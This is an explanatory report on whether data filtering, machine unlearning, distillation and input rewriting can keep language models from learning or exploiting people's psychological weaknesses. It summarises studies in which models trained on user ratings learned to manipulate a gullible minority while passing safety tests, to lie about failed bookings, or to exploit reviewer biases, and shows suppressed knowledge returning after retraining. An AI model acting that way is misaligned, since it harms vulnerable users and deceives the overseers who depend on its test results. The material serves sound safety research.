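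The medical experiments hint incidentally at how much knowledge of people survives a filter aimed at another subject. Rathi and Radford deliberately left psychology, psychiatry and mental illness in the training text. When they asked one of their filtered models how adults get botulism, it gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, and added that people with low self-esteem may be more susceptible. Another model's answer about whether an eye disease could be corrected turned into advice about therapy and empathy. These are single answers from small models, but they suggest that a model can lose most of its medical knowledge and still produce plenty of text about people's troubles.

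### Where models learn about people

The best evidence on whether filtering would transfer to psychology comes from *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* by Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026). They studied OLMo3-7B, a model whose developers published its training text. For each of 5.7 million documents, they estimated whether training on it pushed the weights in a direction that helped the model on a given test. They averaged these estimates within each of 576 categories, which combine a topic, such as literature, with a format, such as a question-and-answer forum.

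One of their tests was SocialIQA, the test of social situations also used on VaultGemma. The other three covered science reasoning, science knowledge and social-science knowledge, and the text that helped most on them was concentrated in documentation and similar formats. The text that helped on SocialIQA was spread far more evenly. Text about literature and social life helped on SocialIQA but hurt on the other tests, and the most helpful format for SocialIQA was customer support.

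If psychology resembles the rest of social science, these results suggest that a developer could find textbook psychology in a limited part of the corpus, as with medicine. Practical understanding of people, however, comes from many parts of the corpus. Customer support text is a prominent source, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep models from learning sales technique, because companies want service assistants to learn from that kind of text.

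Matlin and colleagues partly confirmed their estimates by making the model forget selected documents. Forgetting the most helpful documents within a topic lowered the model's SocialIQA score more than forgetting random documents on the same topic, but they found no significant difference for social-science knowledge. Since some documents matter more than others for social understanding, filtering by influence, as Rathi and Radford propose, might work better than filtering by subject matter. It would take a lot of computing. Matlin and colleagues' whole project used about 37,000 hours on high-end chips, for one small model and a sample of its training text.

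SocialIQA doesn't test manipulation. A model could know that a man who has gambled away the rent money feels desperate without knowing how to sell him another bet. But understanding his desperation is most of what selling him the bet requires, and a filter can hardly remove knowledge of how to exploit people while keeping knowledge of how they feel.

Knowledge of human psychology may also be hard to separate from the ability to understand language. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) presents evidence that language models use some of the same internal mechanisms for theory of mind (working out what other people believe and want) and pragmatics (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words). If that is right, a model trained to be ignorant of people's motives might also fail to understand that "Can you pass the salt?" is a request.

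O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge that comes from a small set of documents, but not propensities, such as a tendency to be toxic, which need no precise knowledge. This may help explain why, when other teams filtered out toxic and harmful text, their models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones.

Knowledge of human weaknesses falls on both sides of this line, since it includes both precise findings from a few papers and things any novel shows. Manipulating people is a propensity, and if this hypothesis is right, filtering is a poor way to prevent it. The hypothesis is still a guess, though it fits the published experiments reasonably well.

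### Could a model infer what the filter removed?

Even a filter that removed every explicit statement about human weaknesses might leave enough hints for a model to reconstruct what was removed. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from scraps of the language in a few of its English training documents.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested a harder kind of inference. In one experiment they trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance or direction between well-known cities and a place called "City 50337". No statement identified the place, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from it. After training, the model could often say that City 50337 was Paris and answer questions about its country and food, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning.

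The same thing happened in four other tasks. For example, models trained on single coin flips could say whether a coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of numbers could often state the function that connected them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in the tasks where the team compared them. But the ability was unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated structures, and GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions at all.

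This result falls far short of rebuilding a censored science. Each hidden location had about 5,000 training examples, all on the same narrow task. The team added them in further training, after the model had learned geography in pretraining. Treutlein and colleagues leave open whether the ability matters in practice.

Later work extends the finding to behaviour, which is closer to psychology. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which models trained to make risky choices could then report that they were risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes one in which a model trained to give birds their 19th-century names began to act more generally as if it belonged to the 19th century. In both cases, the model generalized from narrow examples to a broader trait behind them.

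*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) comes closest to linking a sign with a weakness. Models first learned facts about invented chatbots, including how each one behaves, and then had to identify which chatbot had produced certain replies. GPT-4o could use the facts to do this for some behaviours but not all, and the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of being able to. None of these experiments filtered a subject out of pretraining, so they show that models can make this kind of inference but not how much of a missing subject a model would recover.

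Whether a model can infer missing facts from hints may matter little for psychology. A drug dose is hard to guess from hints, but stories about gamblers say outright that a near miss tempts them to keep playing, so a model that reads these stories has little left to infer.

### What a company can put back

Companies usually modify a filtered language model before customers use it. The betting company might train the model further on its own sales chats, which would have the same effect as the tampering in the medical experiments, even if nobody intended to undo a safeguard.

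O'Brien and colleagues hope that a shortage of good data will hold back people who want to restore a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. The documents and test questions they used belong to a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make. Data on human weakness is much cheaper. A bookmaker produces it every day, along with a record of which messages led customers to make a deposit. A few days of chat at a large company could exceed the 2.09 million tokens that undid suppression in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model.

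The training needn't take much compute either. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that training only a small set of added weights on persuasive text significantly changed how well a model with 8 billion weights could shift attitudes. The paper describes persuasiveness as trainable and separate from the model's ideological leanings. That model had been through ordinary pretraining, so the result doesn't show how quickly one pretrained without psychology would catch up.

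Removing only the most harmful material would not be enough either. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) trained a model on only harmless examples of persuasion. The model then argued for plainly harmful claims in 4% of tests, a small increase from none.

Filtering does even less about sign-to-weakness patterns, because a bookmaker's recommender learns those from betting logs, whatever the language model has or hasn't read.

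Filtering the training text does even less to prevent personal profiling, because the model can still use whatever a customer writes in the prompt. A bookmaker could also put sales advice in the hidden instructions, such as telling the model to mention tonight's losses because customers who are behind will take bigger risks. A model trained without any psychology could follow that advice if it understood the words.

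### What filtering would cost

A filter would also remove knowledge that protects people, such as how to recognise distress, and knowledge needed to tutor psychology students, such as what anchoring is. In Rathi and Radford's medical results, the token-filtered models produced repetitive nonsense or confident falsehoods, such as the answer about botulism, instead of simply admitting ignorance. A filtered model might give similarly bad advice to someone who is grieving, unless the developer also trained it to decline.

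Declining to answer would be reasonable for medicine, because a patient can go to a doctor. It works less well for psychology, because people seldom say that their question involves it. A customer who has been told to move her savings by a scammer posing as her bank may ask only how to make a transfer, leaving the assistant to notice the scam. The filtered models could recognize unfamiliar text, but that wouldn't be enough here because nothing in her question looks unfamiliar. They were also bad at fine distinctions within the subject that had been filtered out of their training text.

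Developers could restore some of the knowledge through the prompt. A tutoring program could look up a textbook chapter before it answers, and a bank's assistant could have a list of common scams in its standing instructions. O'Brien and colleagues suggest something similar for biology, where a provider could give only trusted users' models access to a restricted database. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and approved users the full one. They find that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could add the missing material later at moderate cost.

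Such arrangements suit subjects that few people need. Almost everyone who talks to an assistant needs it to understand people, so the list of approved users would be very long. The betting company would be a difficult case, because its harm-prevention staff could make a good argument for access to the full model, and its marketing staff could then ask to use the same one.

Filters can also remove more than their designers intend. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven filters that developers use to reduce harmful content and found that they affected text mentioning women most. A filter for manipulation might also remove accounts of domestic abuse, since these quote the manipulator at length. A model trained without them would be worse at recognising manipulation when a user describes it.

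Filtering also raises a political objection. *Position* (2026), which argues that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors, points out that keyword filters can remove particular facts or events, while classifiers can remove abstract concepts and viewpoints. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants to filter psychology, because a subject doesn't need its own vocabulary to be filtered. But a government could use the same classifier to remove text about how propaganda works, leaving its citizens with an assistant that can't explain how propaganda works.

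A narrower filter would avoid some of these drawbacks. A developer could remove scam scripts and manuals that teach people to pressure customers, but keep psychology research, fiction and advice to victims. Such manuals are easier to identify than knowledge of people in general, and few users would miss them. The benefit would probably be modest, since a model could learn much of the same technique from advertisements and a company could supply the rest. Still, researchers could run a first test by training two small models, one with the manuals and one without.

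## Can a trained model be made to forget what it knows about human weaknesses?

Once a model has been trained on sales manuals, filtering them out of the data helps only if the developer trains a new model from scratch. Several methods that need less computation modify the existing model instead. They can often stop it from producing information about a subject, but auditors have repeatedly found that the information comes back after a little further training. Nobody seems to have published a test of these methods on persuasion, manipulation or psychology, so the evidence comes from other subjects, such as biology, Korean and Harry Potter.

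### Forgetting one customer

Researchers often say "unlearning" when they mean untraining. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. A customer who uses their legal right to have their records erased needs only untraining.

The formal definition compares the result of untraining with what retraining would have produced. D is the training data, S is the customer's records, and D∖S is everything else. A is the training procedure. Because training involves some randomness, A(D∖S) could turn out to be any of a range of models. U is the untraining method, which adjusts the existing model A(D). It counts as (ε, δ)-untraining if, for every set R of possible models,

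Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

As in differential privacy, smaller values of ε and δ give a stronger guarantee. If both are zero, nobody can tell the adjusted model from one that was never trained on the customer's records.

A model that meets this standard may still predict the customer's behavior accurately. Triantafillou and colleagues explain why with a memorization score, which is the chance that the model gets an example right after training on it, minus the chance that it gets it right without that training. If a betting model predicts a loss chaser's next deposit correctly 91% of the time with his records and 90% of the time without them, the score is 0.01, and untraining would remove almost nothing. The score would be much higher for a customer who bets only on his daughter's birthday, because the model could not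 learn that habit from other customers' records.

The million-customer example shows how little one deletion changes. In it, 40,000 of the 100,000 people who usually deposit late at night chase losses. If the bookmaker perfectly removes one loss chaser's data, the rate among late-night depositors falls from 40% to 39.9994%. If it removes a thousand, the rate is still 39.4%. About 37,000 of the 40,000 would have to ask for deletion before late-night depositors looked no riskier than everyone else. If the first man whose data was removed came back, the model would apply the pattern to him as it does to any newcomer.

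*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with medical information. A developer retrains a model without one person's data but keeps the data of similar people. When a user types in that person's address and demographics, the model can still infer something about their health.

Untraining can be exact for some models. A company can split its data into parts, train a small model on each part and combine their predictions. When a customer asks it to delete their records, it then has to retrain only the models that used them. Bogen and colleagues point out that a company has to plan for this before training, and that the method is very expensive for large generative models.

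Copies of the data can also survive outside the model. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to August 2026, mentions search indexes, caches and the long-term memory of AI agents. It concludes that testing a model alone can't establish that information has gone from the system around it. For example, a bookmaker could make its model forget a customer's chats and still have a note in his file that he is short of money for rent.

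### Forgetting a whole subject

Triantafillou and colleagues reserve "unlearning" for the harder task of removing a concept or behaviour. The developer supplies some examples of it, and the method has to generalize to all the training examples that teach it. The result should be indistinguishable from a model trained on the same data without any of those examples. If the developer supplies a thousand high-pressure sales scripts, the model should also lose what it learned from the other such scripts in its training data.

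Untraining methods don't reliably make a model forget what it knows about human weaknesses. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which such methods failed badly when researchers had found only some of the corrupted examples. The usual tests can also mislead, since a privacy test might detect no trace of the thousand scripts in a model that still sells as well as before.

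The definition also assumes that someone could say which texts belong in S_full. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude general abilities for this reason, giving the example of edge detection in images, which a model may learn from many different pictures. Much practical knowledge of people is similar. Nobody could list the texts that teach a model that frightened people make hasty decisions, so there may be no retrained model to compare the result with, and no clear definition of success.

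### Three ways to change the model

Most methods use two collections of text, a forget set that might contain high-pressure sales scripts and a retain set that might contain ordinary customer-service chats. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) gives the formulas for the main approaches.

**Gradient ascent** runs training backwards. For each passage in the forget set, the algorithm works out how to change the weights so that the model predicts the passage better, and then changes them the opposite way. It usually alternates this with normal training on the retain set. The quantity it minimizes is

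L = E[log π(y | x)] + λ · L_retain

Here π(y | x) is the probability the model gives text y after prompt x, and E is the average over the forget set. L_retain is the model's error on the retain set, and λ sets the weight of that error. The first term can fall without limit because a probability can always get closer to zero. The algorithm therefore keeps lowering the probability of the scripts long after the model has stopped producing them, which can ruin the model's other abilities.

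**Preference-style methods** borrow from the training that teaches chatbots which answers people like. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats each passage in the forget set as a rejected answer and minimizes

L = −(2/β) · E[log σ(−β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)))]

π₀ is the original model, β is a positive constant, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The fraction compares the passage's current probability with its original one. At first the two are equal, and the algorithm pushes as hard as gradient ascent does. The push then fades as the passage becomes less likely. With β = 1, it has fallen to a fifth of its initial strength by the time the passage is one-ninth as likely as before, which makes a collapse less likely. Other methods in this family also supply a preferred answer, such as an invented fact. For a sales assistant, the developer could pair each pushy reply with a neutral one.

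**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** interferes with the model's internal calculations. As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, h(x), and passes it to the next layer. RMU works in three steps:

1. Choose a layer, and a random direction u for its numbers to point in.
2. Train the model so that text from the forget set produces numbers close to c·u at that layer, where c is a fixed size.
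3. At the same time, keep the numbers for the retain set close to what they were in the original model, h₀(x).

The formula adds the errors from steps 2 and 3, with α as the weight on the second:

L = E_forget ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Later layers then receive noise whenever the subject comes up, and the model can't say anything sensible about it. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that much of the effect comes from this noise rather than from lost knowledge. If so, a model treated this way still has to recognise a sales pitch in order to produce noise in response.

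Gradient ascent may work in a similar way, although its inventors meant it to erase knowledge. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used invented facts to examine a model after unlearning. The model represented the facts it had kept much like facts it had never seen, but it represented the facts it was supposed to have forgotten differently. It had apparently learned to recognise those facts and change its behaviour. In another experiment, the model failed at an ordinary question when it was placed next to one about forgotten material, and failed at that one too. A customer who mentioned his gambling while asking about a refund might therefore get no useful answer about the refund.

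### Putting a subject in a removable part

A developer who plans ahead can make knowledge easier to remove. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues reserve a small part of the network for one subject during training and delete that part afterwards. They call the method selective gradient masking.

The researchers tested the method by trying to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. In each block of the network, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. When the model trained on an article labelled as biology, only these reserved parts could change. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved parts off so that the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles could change the whole network. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

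To test how well the removal lasted, researchers trained the model further on a mixture that was half biology until it predicted biology articles as well as an ordinary model did. They did the same with models trained on filtered data and models treated with RMU.

| How the team removed biology | Biology text needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
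| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
| Reserving part of the network and deleting it | 92 million tokens |

The new method was about as durable as the stricter filter, and it preserved more of the model's knowledge of medicine and chemistry. It slowed general learning by around 6%.

The method is attractive for psychology mainly because it tolerates bad labels. In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in Spanish and English. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from one million tokens. Once the reserved part had begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed that part too. Less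 Spanish leaked into the rest of the model when the model was larger, though the largest model tested had only 64 million weights.

What a model learns from an advertisement that a filter would miss might therefore still end up in the reserved part, if that part had been trained on labelled sales manuals. This guess is optimistic, because sales technique lacks the distinctive vocabulary of Spanish or biology. The team also measured only how well their models predicted text, because the models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities.

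### Gone or only hidden?

A low score on a test of forgotten knowledge can mean that the model has lost the knowledge or that it no longer shows it. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* by training models again after unlearning. They used six methods to make Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, forget a set of research abstracts and computer code. One version of gradient ascent reduced the model's accuracy on this material from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. One more training pass through the same material brought accuracy back to about 77%.

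That is a demanding test, since the model was retrained on the same material it had been made to forget. But training on other text, even on unrelated subjects, also restored the knowledge, though more slowly. A bookmaker that trained the model on its own betting rules could therefore accidentally undo some of a developer's unlearning.

Xu, Yue and colleagues also sent models up to 100 deletion requests in a row, as a company with many customers might. Some settings made the models much worse at everything. In some of these cases the damage was permanent, but in others further training repaired it, so a model that seems to have lost its abilities may still retain what it learned. Ideally, a model would permanently forget the chosen material and nothing else. The team found this extremely hard to achieve and reports only one case that looked like it.

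An auditor can sometimes recover supposedly forgotten knowledge without retraining the model. In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models short factual questions after unlearning, then changed the wording around the questions. They scored replies by how much of the correct answer appeared, with a maximum of 1. On 35 questions about Harry Potter, one model scored 0.97 originally and 0.57 after another team had tried to make it forget the books. With different prompts, it scored as high as 0.78.

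Their other results suggest that how well unlearning works depends on when a model learned the material. For one model that had learned about invented authors late in training, NPO reduced the score from 0.73 to 0.26, and no prompt raised it above 0.31. When they tried to use NPO to make Llama 3 forget real celebrities, whom it had learned about in pretraining, its score didn't fall at all. The two tests used different models and settings, so the comparison is loose. Still, knowledge of human weaknesses is more like knowledge of the celebrities, because models learn it throughout pretraining.

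### Copying the model into a new one

Distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one, gives better results. Developers already use it to make smaller and cheaper models. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that it can produce a new model without the knowledge hidden in the existing one.

Researchers first trained a small model on English and Korean, and a second model on English alone to serve as the ideal comparison. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost the same, even on Korean text. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. But when it was trained on Korean again, it improved much faster than the English-only model. A new model that started from random weights and learned to imitate the same outputs picked up Korean about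 as slowly as the English-only model.

In practice no ideal model is available to imitate, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearning methods to suppress Korean and had a new model imitate the result. This also made relearning much slower. To save computing power, they tried damaging the suppressed model instead of starting from nothing:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

θ stands for the weights, N is random noise, and β scales the noise. At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and a larger α destroys more of it. The damaged model then learns to imitate the suppressed one. With enough damage, this resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing power. The developer needed to label only 0.01% of the training data.

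Lee and colleagues also tried the method on a more realistic task, removing knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons from Google's Gemma 2 2B. It again slowed relearning, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a general knowledge test. Lee and colleagues think the score was lower because they could use only a tiny amount of text for the imitation stage.

Distilling a suppressed model into a new one removes only the knowledge that no longer shows in the suppressed model's outputs. A model can stop writing Korean and still be a good English chatbot, but nearly every reply from a customer-service assistant reflects its understanding of people. If the old model still comforts anxious customers and adapts when they are in a hurry, the new one will learn to do the same, along with most of what it needs for a sales pitch.

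### Knowledge that helps and harms

Better algorithms wouldn't settle what to remove. Bogen and colleagues point out that removing the copyrighted pictures of Spiderman from an image model's training data leaves photographs of people in costumes, while removing everything to do with comics, spiders and the colours red and blue would remove far more than intended. They also show a picture resembling Mickey Mouse from a model trained only on openly licensed images. The model could produce it because some of those images were people's own photographs with Mickey in them. A language model could likewise learn about loss aversion without psychology texts, because loss aversion is at least as common in novels and advice columns as Mickey is in holiday photographs.

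A model can also build a dangerous ability from harmless knowledge. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that reconstructs methods for attacking computers from basic programming concepts. A manipulative sales pitch can be built from even more ordinary facts, such as that someone's rent is due on Monday, that a bonus expires at midnight and that people want to undo their mistakes quickly. No developer would remove these facts, because an assistant needs them, and a capable model with a sales goal could probably combine them without having read a sales manual.

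Barez and colleagues rank removal tasks by difficulty. Removing the effect of specific training examples is the easiest, and they regard privacy as the most workable use of unlearning. Removing general knowledge spread across many texts is harder. The hardest task is removing knowledge whose danger depends on the situation, or that becomes dangerous only in combination with other abilities. Most knowledge of human weakness belongs in this last group. For example, a gambling site could use a model's ability to spot loss chasing either to suggest a break or to offer a bonus that encourages more betting.

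They also warn that removal can weaken a model's own safeguards. A model that no longer understands security flaws may fail to avoid them in the code it writes. Similarly, a model that had forgotten how false urgency works might write "decide tonight" in a message without recognising it as pressure. Bogen and colleagues note a related problem with filters that check a model's replies before the user sees them, since a filter has to recognise what it blocks. A company could keep knowledge of manipulation in a filter that can only block messages and remove it from the assistant that writes them, but the assistant needs much of the same knowledge to treat a distressed customer decently.

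Whether a message is harmful can also depend on who sends it and why. A bookmaker's harm-prevention team and its marketing department could both send "You are $300 down tonight." Bogen and colleagues argue that no change to a model can control what people do with its outputs.

### The missing experiment

The published work closest to psychology has other aims. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025), for example, concerns a model's own biases, not its knowledge of human biases. Barez and colleagues discuss models that exploit the known biases of human reviewers to earn higher scores in training. They suggest unlearning might help by removing a model's knowledge of its own situation, such as how its developers train it. That might make it harder for a model to manipulate its reviewers, but it would not protect a bookmaker's customers.

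Researchers could test this directly with existing methods. They could apply RMU to a model, using sales manuals and scam scripts as the forget set. They could then give the model a company's sales goal and measure how often it exploits money worries, as Jiang's team did with unmodified models, to see whether the rate falls. They would also need to check whether it still warns a customer about a caller who pretends to be from her bank. The multiple-choice questions that researchers commonly use to test unlearning of weapons knowledge wouldn't be enough, because a model can exploit a bias it can't define.

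### When hiding knowledge is enough

Defenders of unlearning reply that it doesn't have to be perfect. Ren and colleagues suggest that a privacy law may require real removal, but that suppression may be enough when the aim is to keep a model from giving out harmful knowledge. Shilov and colleagues present their method as one layer of defence among several. Xu, Yue and colleagues found that only retraining reliably restored what a model had forgotten, and someone who uses a closed model through a website can't retrain it. Chen's results show that clever prompts sometimes recover part of the knowledge, but a developer that monitors conversations may notice repeated attempts.

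This is a good argument when the danger comes from an outsider, such as someone who wants help with a weapon. But with manipulation, the company that runs the assistant may want the knowledge back. A bookmaker that uses a model with downloadable weights can restore the knowledge by training the model on its own sales chats, just as it could after filtering, and nobody outside the company would know. The model's developer also has no control over the recommender that the bookmaker trains itself.

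The defence works best against a bookmaker that rents a closed model. The developer can refuse to train the model on chats selected because they led to deposits, and can look for instructions to exploit customers' losses. Suppression would then make getting around the rules somewhat slower and more expensive.

But a developer with that much control doesn't need to target knowledge. Bogen and colleagues observe that methods for suppressing outputs are closer to alignment (training a model to behave as its developer intends) than to forgetting. GPT-5.4-mini's advice against the airline's seat fee is probably a result of such training.

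## Can a system be stopped from working out a user's weaknesses in conversation?

Limits on training data don't stop customers from revealing their weaknesses in conversation. If a customer types, "I've lost the rent money and I can't sleep," a model needs only ordinary knowledge to infer that the customer is in distress.

Most people are less direct, but weak clues add up. Suppose 10% of a bookmaker's customers have money troubles, and those customers are twice as likely as others to make each of four remarks, such as asking how fast a withdrawal clears. If the remarks are otherwise unrelated, each one doubles the odds that a customer has money troubles. All four raise the odds from 1:9 to 16:9, a probability of 64%. With three, the probability is still 47%.

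### What people give away without meaning to

Language models made this kind of attribute inference cheap. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked nine models to infer eight attributes, including age, income, location and relationship status, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer about 95% of the time. The models cost a hundredth as much as human readers and worked 240 times as fast. In one example, a user complained about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that the user lived in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

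The 85% figure is less alarming than it sounds because it measures how often the models matched careful readers on attributes those readers could infer from the comments. The researchers spent about 112 hours reading, found 1,184 of a possible 4,160 attributes, and used their own labels as the right answers. Only 53 of the labels concerned income, the attribute closest to an exploitable weakness.

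People also leave clues without writing anything. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) used 435,314 Facebook advertisements that 891 Australian volunteers saw between 2021 and 2023. Gemini 2.0 Flash described each advertisement, guessed the viewer's traits from each browsing session, then combined its notes from all of that person's sessions. It got gender right for 76% of people, the exact age bracket (out of seven) for 41%, and the preferred party for 42%, where random draws from national figures would get about 20%. For exact income bracket, it did no better than always guessing the most common one.

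The advertisements carry this information because Facebook's delivery system selects who sees each one. In 2022 its owner, Meta, stopped letting advertisers target people by sensitive categories such as health causes and political beliefs, but the system still learns which people respond to which advertisements. Chen and colleagues found that gambling advertisements went more often to socioeconomically vulnerable people. Any browser extension with permission to read web pages, such as a coupon finder, could collect the advertisements and use them to infer information about the viewer.

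An assistant that can browse the web can look for evidence about a user itself. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave models only usernames from the social network X. They report that the models inferred age, gender, social class and political leaning with moderate to high accuracy in a sample of 1,384 survey participants. On a small set of accounts the team had invented, the models relied partly on names and profile pictures.

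### Personality and mood

Psychological traits are harder to infer than demographic ones. According to *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a model trained on more than three million job-interview transcripts predicted personality scores with an average correlation of 0.37, close to what Ye's team found for people's writing. Two-hour interviews allowed much closer matches. Such a test takes little work to set up. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) prompts a general-purpose model to note the speaker's tone, look for cues and score five traits from 1 to 5.

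The largest study of real chats found only a weak signal of depression. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 766 people who had also filled in a standard questionnaire on depressive symptoms. About a quarter reached the threshold for moderate symptoms. They held 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for everyone else, and 2.2% of their conversations were about loneliness or isolation, compared with 0.8%.

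Those averages didn't identify individuals well. The best predictor that Sehgal and colleagues built from users' language scored 0.591, where 0.5 is guessing. Of the people it flagged, 34% had at least moderate symptoms of depression, and it missed about half of the people with such symptoms. The researchers rightly conclude that it isn't accurate enough for screening. It might still be useful to a marketing department, since picking users at random would give a list on which 25% had these symptoms. The predictor used word counts and similar features, so a language model that read the conversations might do better.

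### The picture of the user inside a model

A chatbot can adapt to a user's trait without mentioning it, so researchers have started to look for the trait in the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model reads. They usually train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the trait from those numbers. In a talk on chatbots, the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas (2024) described a probe that distinguished upper-class from lower-class users with 97% accuracy. She also said that when a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe predicts wealth but may be detecting a word associated with wealth rather than any conclusion about the user.

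Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, address this problem by starting from what the model itself would answer about the user. Their method has four steps:

1. Show the model a conversation, ask it multiple-choice questions about the user (for example, whether their income is low, middle or high), and record the probability b of each answer.
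2. Take the activations h at the end of the conversation and compress them into 128 numbers, v = A·h.
3. Ask a second copy of the model the same questions without showing it the conversation, but add B·v to its activations.
4. Adjust A and B until the second copy's answer probabilities, b̂, are as close as possible to b.

Training minimizes the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(b ‖ b̂), which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The second copy isn't given the conversation, so any information it has about the user must come from the 128 numbers. Researchers can read those numbers with a probe, or change them and see what the model does.

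Holmov and colleagues tried this on three models with seven or eight billion weights, using about 58,000 conversations and prompts. They covered 13 attributes, including income, emotional state and trust in AI. On Llama-3.1-8B, changing the 128 numbers switched 78% of the model's answers about the user to the chosen value. An equally strong push on the full activations switched 21%, and a random push switched 13%. Attributes that the researchers meant to leave alone also changed 37% of the time. The method reveals only what a model would answer about a user, and that answer may be wrong.

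An auditor who trains a probe on invented customers saying "I am poor" could miss much of what a chatbot infers from ordinary talk. Probes trained on users who announce their traits scored 0.98 or 0.99 (an F1 score averaged over the possible answers) on more users of that kind, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on the same test.

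Other teams have found similar representations of the user in larger systems. Work on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread translates the activations of Claude models into text that includes traits of the user, such as gender. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces unfounded fears. Its decoders extracted such inferences from activations better than asking the model directly did. *User Awareness in Frontier Models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues) reports that models can identify some authors from writing style alone, and that some models are less suspicious of a risky request when it seems to come from a well-known AI researcher.

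### Learning whom to target

Training can teach a model which of these inferences lead to higher reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had Llama-3-8B talk to simulated users who gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They trained the model towards the replies users liked and away from those they disliked, then repeated the process with the updated model.

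In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement. A short background text implied that this minority was gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when they were only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else. The result held when the text didn't describe them as gullible, so the model could apparently tell the groups apart in other ways.

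The model learned by trial and error how to recognize gullible people and which tactics worked on them, so there was nothing for a filter to remove beforehand. The developer's most direct remedy would be to stop training on users' ratings. Ratings from paid annotators are somewhat safer, because the model usually has no information about the annotator and can't tailor its tactics to one person's weakness.

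Williams and colleagues tried two less drastic remedies. Mixing standard safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings but backfired in one, where a travel assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking customers out of travelling instead. Public tests for flattery and toxicity didn't detect the harmful behaviour, since the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as before training.

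Other language models simulated all of these users, and real gullible people may be harder to recognise or less consistent in what they reward. Still, the training method was simple, and the same pattern appeared in larger models from another developer.

### Rewriting the message first

Users can try to remove the clues before a model sees them. Staab and colleagues found that commercial anonymizing tools weren't enough, because they removed names and places but left slang and context. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does better by using the attack to find what needs rewriting. In each round, one model infers the writer's traits through step-by-step reasoning, another marks the words that contributed most, and a third rewrites those passages.

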